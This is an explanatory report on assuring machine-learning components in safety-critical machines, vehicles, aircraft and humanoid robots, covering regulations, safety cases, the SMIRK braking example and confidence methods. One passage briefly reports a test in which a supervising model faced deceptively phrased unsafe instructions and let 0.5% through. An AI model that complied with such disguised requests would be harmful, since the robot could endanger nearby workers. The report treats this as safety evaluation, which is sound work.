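Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on January 20, 2027. Until then, a manufacturer selling the blade machine in the EU has to satisfy the directive. The new regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines that have such systems built in. Manufacturers can certify many other machines themselves.

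The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps adjusting its parameters while the machine runs clearly qualifies. A camera network with frozen parameters is a less clear case, because its behaviour came from learning but will not evolve in the workshop. On a narrow reading, the regulation would require outside assessment mainly for networks that learn in use, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows only where they cannot affect the safety function. The frozen networks that manufacturers are more likely to install might then not need the assessment. A blue glove is equally dangerous under either reading, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask for the assessment anyway.

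The regulation also requires that a machine with a self-evolving control system stay within its defined task and movement space, allow people to correct it at any time, and be able to record data on safety-related decisions. These requirements are sensible, but they do not limit how often the network may fail to detect a hand.

ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine controls, does set such a limit for hardware. It assigns each safety function a required *performance level* (PL), from a to e, based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the harm. A machine that could sever a hand, is opened often and gives the operator some chance to react needs PL d, which allows 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same band as SIL 2. Engineers calculate the achieved level from the reliability of the parts, the redundancy, the share of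 failures that diagnostics detect and the measures against common-cause failures. This calculation does not account for a network's errors, so a camera and processor that never broke would get an excellent result even if the network missed every blue glove.

The EU's AI Act was due to add requirements for AI in safety components. They cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but set no general error limit. On June 16, 2026, the European Parliament approved later dates for high-risk systems. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products as a safety component. The same amendments carve out machinery, so the Machinery Regulation matters more for the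 blade camera. Aviation is also treated separately, with the AI Act working through changes to aviation law.

### Comparison of the four sectors

| Sector and document | Binding in December 2026? | What it asks of a learned component | Evidence left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road: ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 | No | An argument that its errors create no unreasonable risk | The component's allowed failure rate, and methods for each ASIL |
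| Road: Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Yes, in the EU | Safe behaviour of the whole vehicle, with fixed limits for some situations | The overall acceptance criterion, which the manufacturer sets |
| Road: UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and Regulation No. 185 | No. 26 only through national law; No. 185 not yet in force | A safety case, several kinds of test and monitoring after sale | How much evidence is enough |
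| Aviation: EASA's AI proposals, ARP6983 / ED-324 | No, but existing airworthiness rules bind | Learning assurance, with both a DAL and a numerical objective expected | When data are representative, and how to derive performance limits |
| Rail: EN 50126, EN 50716, EN 50129 | Yes, for train control in the EU | The same hazard rate as any other safety function | How a neural network could demonstrate it |
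| Machinery: Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Not until January 20, 2027; the 2006 directive binds | Independent assessment if it is "self-evolving" | Whether frozen networks count, and what error rate is acceptable |
| Machinery: ISO 13849-1 | No | A performance level for the whole safety function | How to include the network's errors |

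## Combining the evidence in a safety case and keeping it valid

The UN driving rules, ISO/PAS 8800 and several other documents call for manufacturers to provide a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a learned component, the evidence may include a hazard analysis, a fault tree, test results, a proof and a monitor, none of which is enough by itself. Much of this evidence goes out of date when developers retrain the network.

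### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the airport sign detector misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations". *Evidence* is a record of something people observed, measured or analysed, such as a test log. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Engineers often draw all three as a tree, using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or a similar notation.

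A *defeater* is a reason a claim may fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak, for instance because every test used the same 40 signs. The claim may still be true, but it needs better support. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as recorded approaches in which the detector missed the sign.

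Many defeaters are unstated assumptions. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, which works only if enough heat passes through their clothing. They suggest that suppliers deliver each component with its own small safety case, listing the component's guarantees and assumptions. For each assumption, the manufacturer then has to find another component whose guarantees cover it, or restrict how customers use the machine, for instance by banning certain clothing. One implementation, the Digital Dependability Identity, links the claims electronically to the hazard analysis, the system design and the fault trees, so an auditor can trace an assumption to the analysis behind it.

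### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a process from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. It is mainly for models that developers train on labelled data before use. For a car that must detect pedestrians, the stages are:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers use the vehicle's hazard analysis to decide what the component must do. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position.
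2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into something they can measure. For example, the box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person.
3. **Data.** They specify, collect and check separate data sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the model, test it internally and record why they chose its design.
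5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on the verification data, prove formal properties of it, or both.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the complete system in realistic scenarios, and plan how it will handle the model's errors and any conditions it was not designed for.

Each stage ends with a template for the corresponding part of the argument. The guidance also gives examples of how to tolerate errors. For example, software can ignore a failure to detect a pedestrian for a few frames, because people do not vanish. Uber's software in Tempe did almost the opposite when it discarded its tracking history.

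AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis gave the component the right requirements. Its verification template also leaves two claims undeveloped: that the test platform represents the real one, and that a formal model represents the trained network and its surroundings. A team could therefore complete every template and still have no argument for either claim. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that AMLAS focuses on development and does not fully address models that learn in use.

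### UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole product rather than only its learned component. It requires a safety case and lists topics to address, such as maintenance, misuse and interaction with people nearby, but largely leaves the methods and acceptance criteria to the manufacturer. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. Nine had used checklists, some based on standards such as UL 4600. A checklist helps find forgotten topics, but it does not show whether the reasoning about them is sound.

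Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, limits the reasoning in a safety case to five kinds of step: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, dividing it into parts, calculating it from other claims, and supporting it with evidence. As far as possible, the smaller claims must logically imply the larger one. An argument that divides difficult-to-detect signs into faded, dirty and partly hidden ones therefore needs a *side claim* that no other kind of sign is difficult to detect. Authors who cannot support the side claim must leave the gap visible.

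Evidence must also distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure of its weight, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

weight = [P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] ÷ [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the sign detector's misses are spread evenly, as in Pai's calculation, and the alternative is that it never detects 1% of signs.

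| Evidence | Probability if misses are spread evenly | Probability if it never detects 1% of signs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed sign in 15,000 operations, with a different sign each time | 47% | Practically 0% | 1.00 |
| No missed sign in 15,000 operations past the same 40 signs | 47% | 45% | 0.03 |

Both tests have the same length and perfect result, but the one with 40 signs does almost nothing to rule out this fault. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact numbers here, and such judgements would be enough to reveal the problem.

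Authors finish when they have examined every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may accept small residual doubts but must do so explicitly. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the framework leaves practitioners to set the threshold for enough confidence. Chen and colleagues find that it also lacks a standard way to check that a case covers everything relevant. They propose examining each development phase under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the sign detector, this could prompt someone to ask who cleans the camera lens.

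### The SMIRK pedestrian-braking case

Complete safety cases are usually confidential. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS and released the code, the data and all 34 documents it requires.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor, which is a second neural network called an *autoencoder*, then checks whether the image is out-of-distribution. It compresses the image, tries to reconstruct it, and rejects the object if the reconstruction is poor. If both networks accept the object as a pedestrian and it passes a few plausibility rules, SMIRK brakes.

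The hazard analysis identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something other than a pedestrian (*ghost braking*). The driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do almost nothing about ghost braking, so the system has a monitor. The operational design domain is deliberately easy: a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

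Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on about 209,000 simulated images:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

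The top row seems inconsistent with the one below because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the pedestrians visible within 80 metres, the network detected 99.9% without the monitor and 98.0% with it.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all four of its requirements, but it does not meet them all as written, with or without the monitor. Without the monitor, the network produces twice the permitted number of false detections. With it, 2.3% of sequences contain two or more misses, although the written requirement allows 1%. The test used a limit of 3%, and the paper does not explain the change.

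Of the 2,762 missed detections that the monitor added across the whole test set, 2,546 were images of one man, a construction worker. The men in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because his clothing was unfamiliar. SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the monitor has rejected, so one wrong rejection could disable braking for the rest of the encounter. Road workers are among the pedestrians a car is most likely to meet on a country road, so this failure is a serious defeater.

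In 25 complete driving scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, it cut the impact speed from 11 to about 3 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s. There was about a second before impact, so full braking should have slowed the car much more. There was no delay in the log between the radar alarm and the braking command, which suggests a problem in the radar or the brakes, neither of which a safety case for the learned component alone would cover.

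SMIRK did not brake in any of its 26 test runs with simple shapes such as cubes and cones. Even if those runs were a random sample, the true rate of ghost braking could be as high as 11%. Real roads also have deer, dogs and road signs, which the simulator did not include. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this lack of variety. They also relied on testing rather than formal verification, which they considered too immature for a network this complex.

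### A compact case for the airport sign detector

The top claim for the sign detector is that its missing alerts create no more risk than aviation permits. It could rest on seven smaller claims:

| Claim | Main support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A missing alert has only minor effects | Hazard analysis | Available, if pilots keep looking for signs themselves |
| 2. Missing at most 2 signs in 10,000 operations is good enough | Fault tree | Available |
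| 3. The stated conditions cover the signs and weather that aircraft will meet | Hazard analysis and a survey of airports | **No evidence** |
| 4. The complete function misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 operations | Test data: 15,000 operations past different signs without a miss | **No evidence** |
| 5. The software confirms a sign whenever at least 6 of 12 images are detections | Formal proof | **No evidence**, but feasible with existing tools |
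| 6. The crew finds out when the detector is unreliable | Monitor that compares alerts with a map of signs | **No evidence** |
| 7. Claims 1 to 6 remain true in service | Operating records | **No evidence** |

Most of the evidence is missing because Pai's study set requirements without testing a network. The argument also needs a side claim that nothing else, such as a broken loudspeaker, can suppress the alert. The fault tree can support this claim with hardware failure rates.

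The table omits the requirement that the network miss at most 10% of individual images. This requirement is a useful target for developers, but meeting it does not establish claim 4, because errors in successive images are correlated.

Claim 5 is the easiest to complete, but proving it would add little, because even a correct voting rule cannot confirm a sign that the network misses in every image. Claim 6 is harder than it looks, because the network is most useful for temporary signs, which a map-based monitor is least able to check. If the map were always complete, the aircraft could use it to warn the crew without the network. Claim 3 probably deserves attention first, because a test can support claim 4 only if its signs resemble those at real airports.

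### Whether one number can express confidence

A manager might prefer a single figure, such as "92% confident", to a table with five gaps. *Subjective logic* is one way to calculate it. It represents an opinion about a claim as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, calculate them from *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it:

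belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

With 98 favourable observations and none against, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. Unlike a plain probability, these two values distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

Other formulas combine opinions. If two independent tests each give 98 favourable observations, combining them reduces the uncertainty from 0.02 to about 0.01. But if the two results are different scores calculated from the same 98 images, the second score adds no information and the uncertainty should stay at 0.02. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real safety cases often violate the independence assumption in this way. Averaging the opinions can handle dependent evidence, but someone first has to notice that the evidence is dependent.

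The result also depends on the opinions that experts assign to the steps of the argument. In Herd and colleagues' worked example, each step has a belief of 0.95, so belief in the top claim is only 0.86 even with complete belief in all the evidence. A chain of ten such steps would give about 0.6. The writer of a safety case could therefore raise the figure by merging steps, without learning anything new about the system.

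Bayesian methods start with a prior probability for a claim and update it with evidence. If the two versions of the sign detector are equally likely at first, passing the test with 40 signs would raise the probability of evenly spread misses from 50% to only 51%, while passing the test with different signs would raise it to almost 100%. This works well for two precise alternatives. A *Bayesian network* extends it to a whole argument, but experts must supply a probability for every piece of evidence and more numbers for the links. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) criticises earlier methods for not justifying the formulas that carry confidence up to the top claim.

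According to Diemert and colleagues, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of quantified confidence and mostly failed, or got implausible results. Of the 19 practitioners, 13 had a negative opinion of methods for quantifying confidence, and only two had used one on a real system. Participants asked what a confidence of 0.82 means and whether 0.87 would be enough to deploy. Some feared that managers would trust a baseless number more than no number. The methods also take a lot of work. One recent method needs at least three inputs for every element of the argument, or more than 1,500 for a case with 500 elements. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportions may not apply to the whole field, but their objections are sound.

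An overall confidence figure also doesn't show which claims need more work. Suppose engineers are 99% confident in claim 4 and 50% confident in claim 3. Multiplying these gives almost the same result as 70% confidence in both, but the first case calls for a survey of airports to support claim 3, while the second calls for work on both claims. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They examine the positive argument, the defeaters and the residual doubts separately.

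Numbers are useful within a safety case. Testers can measure a failure rate, and engineers can vary the inputs of a Bayesian network to see which doubts matter most. Combining all the evidence into one confidence figure is much harder to justify, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes calculating confidence as a research topic.

### Understood components or a trusted model

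A safety case can base its argument on the learned model itself or on the components around it. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the trustworthiness and dependability perspectives. In the first, developers argue that careful training and testing have made the model reliable. In the second, they assume as little as possible about the model and rely on guards whose designs are well understood. Engineers already treat purchased software of unknown quality in much the same way.

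Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective because they consider large networks too poorly understood. They accept that many guards need machine learning, for instance to recognise a pedestrian. They propose putting simpler or different guards around the learned ones, with conventional components as the last layer. They regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and see merit in both.

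SMIRK is close to the trustworthiness end because its main guard is another neural network trained on much the same images. Its few plausibility rules are easier to understand, but they can only prevent braking and cannot detect a pedestrian the system has missed. The sign detector needs much less confidence, so its safety argument can rely more on statistical testing. For a function whose failure could kill someone, Bloomfield and Rushby's position is safer if an adequate guard exists. If none does, their approach shows that the case is weak but does not fix it.

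### Confirmation bias

People who prepare a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, whose accident model underlies STPA, is a prominent critic of safety cases for this reason. A frequently cited example is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

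Defenders reply that teams should search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards. Twelve of the 19 practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study had used defeaters. One said that their team had written safety cases for several releases of a product before trying the method, and then discovered about 25 problems they had never noticed, about 12 of which were not easy to fix. This is a single account, but it shows that ordinary safety cases can miss many problems and that searching for defeaters can find them.

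Assurance 2.0 requires safety case authors to consider the opposite of each claim at every step. They can also write a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe. External reviewers help too, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that reviewers usually arrive late, when changes are expensive.

Nobody has a good rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, though. Authors can also reword ordinary claims as defeaters and then resolve them, which makes the case look more thorough than it is. The number of resolved defeaters is therefore a poor measure of safety. It is better to have someone who did not write the case look for specific mismatches. For SMIRK, a reviewer who compared each written requirement with its test limit would have found the change from 1% to 3%.

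### What retraining, new hardware and drift do to the evidence

A safety case describes one version of a system in one environment. This table shows what typically happens to the evidence for a camera-based detector when either changes:

| Evidence | Retrained network | New camera or processor | Drifting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Mostly survives; check for new kinds of error | Redo for the new parts and their timing | Add the new conditions |
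| Fault tree | Structure survives; replace the network's failure probability | Replace hardware failure rates; recheck shared causes | Structure survives; replace probabilities that depend on the inputs |
| Test data | Unused images survive; repeat the tests | New camera: collect new images. New processor: repeat the tests | Collect new images, adjust the proportions and repeat the tests |
| Proof about the network | Redo | Survives as mathematics; recheck rounding and the input range | Remains true; check that it still covers the inputs |
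| Proof about conventional software | Survives if the software and its interfaces are unchanged | Recheck the compiler, timing and interfaces | Remains true; recheck assumptions about the inputs |
| Monitor | Survives if independent of the network; otherwise readjust and retest | Retest timing and sensor range | Retest misses and false alarms |
| Operating record | Weak evidence for the new version | Weak evidence if images or timing differ | Past record survives but may not predict the future |

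Drift is the easiest change to overlook because the software stays the same. If airports replace painted signs with illuminated ones, the old test results are still accurate for painted signs, but they don't cover the illuminated signs that aircraft now encounter.

Evidence about an earlier version of a system may be worth little after a change. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that marks test results as right or wrong. If engineers checked this program only on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed, the check provides no information about whether the program marks the changed parts correctly. Hawkins and colleagues likewise require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

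Repeating a test can take little work if the team kept its recordings. The sign detector only issues alerts, so developers can replay the images from 15,000 taxi operations through a retrained network and count the missed signs. Replay is less useful for emergency braking, because once the new network brakes at a different moment, the recording no longer matches what the camera would have captured.

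Developers also use up test data by looking at the results. If they train on the signs that the detector missed, those signs can no longer serve as an independent test. Testing many versions on the same data causes a similar problem. If 20 versions all miss the target slightly, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A team that releases updates regularly therefore needs fresh test data each time, and should plan for this in its safety case from the beginning.

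### Operational indicators and pre-approved changes

UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators* to keep a safety case valid after release. Each one links a measurement to a claim in the case and sets a threshold, so a measurement that crosses the threshold shows which part of the case may be wrong. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average number of detections per flight, is not linked to a claim.

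For claim 4 in the sign detector's case, an airline could count missing alerts by comparing alerts with a map, and investigate if it finds three or more in 10,000 operations. A detector that misses 0.5 signs per 10,000 operations on average would trigger an investigation in only about 1.4% of such periods, while one that misses 10 would trigger it in 99.7%. At 4 misses, twice the permitted rate, the chance is about 76%, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed for a while.

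Tracking a more frequent event would give an earlier warning. In Pai's idealised calculation, the network misses at least four of the twelve images in about 2.6% of approaches, which is roughly 500 times as often as it fails to confirm a sign. A sustained rise in that rate could reveal a dirty lens or a new type of sign before many alerts are missing. An indicator for claim 3 could count signs of a type absent from the test data.

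When an indicator shows a problem, the manufacturer may need to retrain the network quickly, but a new approval can take months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this for medical devices with *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and once the FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. FDA guidance from December 2024 on devices with AI describes three parts:

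- **Description of modifications:** which changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, including the pass marks.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

A comparable plan for the sign detector might allow retraining with more images of faded signs if the new version passes a fresh test of 15,000 operations and detects every known type of sign at least as well as before. Changing the camera or relaxing the voting rule from six detections to five would need new approval, because either could invalidate other parts of the case. The plan saves administrative time but does not reduce the evidence needed for each update. The plan's quality depends on its pass marks, and the average miss rate per image would be a poor one.

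## General-purpose models in safety-critical systems

The sign detector has one task, so its manufacturer can list in advance which changes are acceptable and how to test them. A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks, which its users choose by typing or speaking instructions. Some now control robots. When Google DeepMind (2026) asked a humanoid robot to put a watering can into a green bin, the robot walked to a table and picked up the can.

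### Premises that become doubtful

Suppose a factory buys such a robot to move metal parts, and workers instruct it in ordinary language. The interlock on the blade machine has to prevent one hazardous event, contact with a moving blade, whereas the robot's hazardous events depend on what people ask it to do. It could block a fire exit with a crate, hand someone a hot part or wipe a machine with a flammable solvent. A team can analyse each of these, but a worker may later give an instruction that nobody has analysed.

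The operational design domain is hard to bound for the same reason. The factory can specify the floor, the lighting and the parts, but instructions are also operating conditions, and there is no complete list of what people might say. Physical conditions can be surprising too. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, a robot from Fauna Robotics walked on almost every surface until it tripped on a high-friction carpet.

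The robot's failure rate depends heavily on its operational profile, which nobody knows before the workers start using it. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports success rates for one model and one type of robot hand, ranging from 92% at unscrewing a light bulb to 32% at a dustpan task. If nine tenths of the robot's tasks were unscrewing bulbs and the rest were the dustpan task, it would succeed 86% of the time, compared with 38% if the proportions were reversed.

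The supplier may also change the model. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had nine language models control a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. Despite this large improvement, a factory that switched to the newer model could no longer rely on its old tests.

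Test evidence applies to a model version together with its control software. In an experiment with physical robot arms, Robocurve changed only the software that connects the model to the arms. The arms then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

### Khlaaf's operational design domain for general models

Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain for a general-purpose model before assessing its risk. Evaluating the model for every conceivable task would be intractable. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, and by the same reasoning a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

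The domain has five categories. This table applies them to the factory robot:

| Category | What it covers | Examples for the factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The area of use | Moving parts from crates to trays |
| Users and agents | People who use, train, supervise or are affected by the system | Worker giving instructions, technician, passing cleaner |
| Vector | Where a hazard can arise, such as sensors, data, interfaces or maintenance | Misheard word, dirty camera, model update |
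| Protected characteristics | Attributes such as age, disability and language | Worker in a wheelchair, worker with an unfamiliar accent |
| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Parts, production data, the robot itself |

Assessors go through the categories in combination and look for hazards. They record each hazard's possible triggers and effects, rate its severity and likelihood, add countermeasures and rate it again. They repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

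For the factory robot, combining "sensor" with "disability" would raise the question of whether the robot detects a worker in a wheelchair. Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from doing what the user intends. If a worker says "put that crate by the door" and the robot blocks the fire exit, it has followed the instruction correctly but created a hazard. An analysis that looked only for misunderstood instructions would miss that hazard.

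The proposal is harder to carry out than it looks, because Khlaaf's sample lists produce about 36,000 combinations for a single application, from 16 kinds of user or agent, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets. Most are irrelevant to a robot that moves brackets, so assessors have to decide which to examine. The lists also lack entries for floor conditions, loads and robot speed, although Khlaaf encourages assessors to add categories.

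A more serious problem is that "manufacturing" does not limit what workers may ask for. The robot's domain would have to list the permitted tasks, parts and areas. With twenty permitted tasks, a team could do a HAZOP on each, and conventional software could reject any destination outside the permitted areas. The robot would be much less general, but it could still be easier to adapt than a conventional one, because a new task might need only a new analysis, not a new program.

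If workers can phrase their requests freely, another learned model will probably have to decide whether to permit each one. Google DeepMind tested such a model on instructions that disguise unsafe requests. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. A failure rate of 0.5% would be in the SIL 2 band if these instructions were a realistic sample of demands, but the testers wrote them to be deceptive. The test also used only hundreds of instructions. If there were 200, a result of 99.5% would mean one failure, and the true failure rate could be over 2%.

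Because Khlaaf does not specify failure probabilities, the method can help engineers find out what the robot's safety functions must prevent, but not whether those functions meet a safety integrity level (SIL).

### Task success and dangerous failures

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that Apollo 2, a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model, had picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. On working production lines, the robot took metal brackets from crates of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed.

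In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, also from November, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine.

These results cannot validly be compared with the SIL bands, although a failure rate of 4% looks like SIL 1 and 39% looks too high for any SIL. Most failed tasks harm nobody, because a bracket in the wrong slot only causes a delay. The robot can also hit and injure a passing worker, then place the bracket correctly, and the task still counts as a success.

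Suppose the robot handles 120 brackets an hour. At a 96% success rate, it fails 4.8 times an hour. To meet the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, no more than one in 4.8 million failed attempts could be dangerous, even if every successful attempt were harmless. The success rate does not measure what proportion of failures are dangerous.

Two other results are closer to a measure of harm. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 increased safe task completion by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. Infobae gives only these increases, not the completion rates. A 43% increase from 50% would give about 72%, and from 65%, about 93%. Neither rate would show how many of the remaining tasks were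 unsafe rather than unfinished.

To measure a dangerous-failure rate, testers would have to count how often the robot breaks a limit on its speed, force or distance from a person, and divide that count by the hours it works near people. The 3 million failure-free hours needed for SIL 2 would all have to be run with the same model and a realistic mix of tasks.

### Protecting people around the robot

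It is more practical to protect people with conventional safety functions that do not depend on the instruction. These include fences with interlocked gates, emergency stops, limits on speed and force, and laser scanners that stop the robot when someone comes too close. A scanner's safety function can stay the same whether the robot is sorting brackets or stacking boxes.

As with the blade machine, the distance at which the scanner must trigger depends on the stopping time, but here the robot moves too. A simplified formula for the minimum distance is

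distance = *p* × (*T* + *S*) + *r* × *T* + *b*

where *p* is the person's speed, *r* the robot's speed, *T* the time before braking starts, *S* the time the robot then needs to stop and *b* its braking distance. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot stops in another 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres, the minimum distance is 1.1 metres. Engineers also add a margin for measurement errors and for the reach of anything the robot carries.

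A language model would be far too slow for this job. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. With a reaction time of three seconds, the minimum distance in the example would be 8.6 metres. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would lose access to it if the internet connection failed.

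Scanners and force limits do not protect against some hazards, such as a crate blocking a fire exit or a cloth soaked in solvent. The factory can prevent some of these hazards by marking forbidden areas on the robot's map and keeping dangerous materials out of its reach. These measures again depend on a list of permitted tasks and objects.

### Humanoids and their missing standard

Engineers can usually make a fixed robot arm safe by cutting its power and applying its brakes. A humanoid may fall over if it loses power. As a rough model, consider a rigid rod 1.7 metres tall that tips over from an upright position. Its top hits the floor at

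√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 m/s

or about 25 km/h. An emergency stop could therefore injure someone standing nearby. A safer response might be to crouch or sit down first, but this requires power and working balance control. It can also fail. Understanding Robots reports that some older robots from Agility Robotics occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had moved out of position over time.

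Balance control thus becomes part of the safety function. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Artificial Analysis also used a separate controller to keep its simulated humanoid balanced. This separation could let engineers replace the language model without repeating all the balance tests, provided the controller rejects any command that would make the robot fall. But a pretrained controller is also a learned component and needs its own safety evidence.

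Existing standards do not deal well with humanoid robots. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable without active control. According to BSI, the British standards body, the main standards do not cover industrial humanoids because ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 (for driverless industrial trucks) excludes robots that actively balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

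The planned standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill part of this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but it does not cover homes. It is still a committee draft, and a second part will cover the integration of these robots into specific applications.

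Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development of the humanoid safety standard began in July 2025 and should take three years. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This makes sense while the technology is changing quickly, but the finished standard might not specify what evidence a learned balance controller needs. Until it is published, pilots like the one at Mercedes-Benz have to rely on general machinery law and their own risk assessments.

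### A transformer architecture for vehicles

Most large language models are *transformers*, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to relate different parts of their input to one another. Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose a transformer for cars that borrows ideas from ASIL decomposition. In simplified form, it looks like this:

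```
Camera ──────→ Encoder ─┐
LiDAR ───────→ Encoder ─┼─→ Shared latent space ─→ Decoders ─→ Objects,
Driver's text → Encoder ─┘                                     commands
```

Each encoder converts one kind of input into numbers in a common format, the *latent space*. The transformer combines these numbers, and decoders turn the result into outputs such as object positions or driving commands. If the camera fails, the LiDAR encoder still supplies information. Kirchner and colleagues compare the encoders to redundant channels and the combining step to a voting mechanism.

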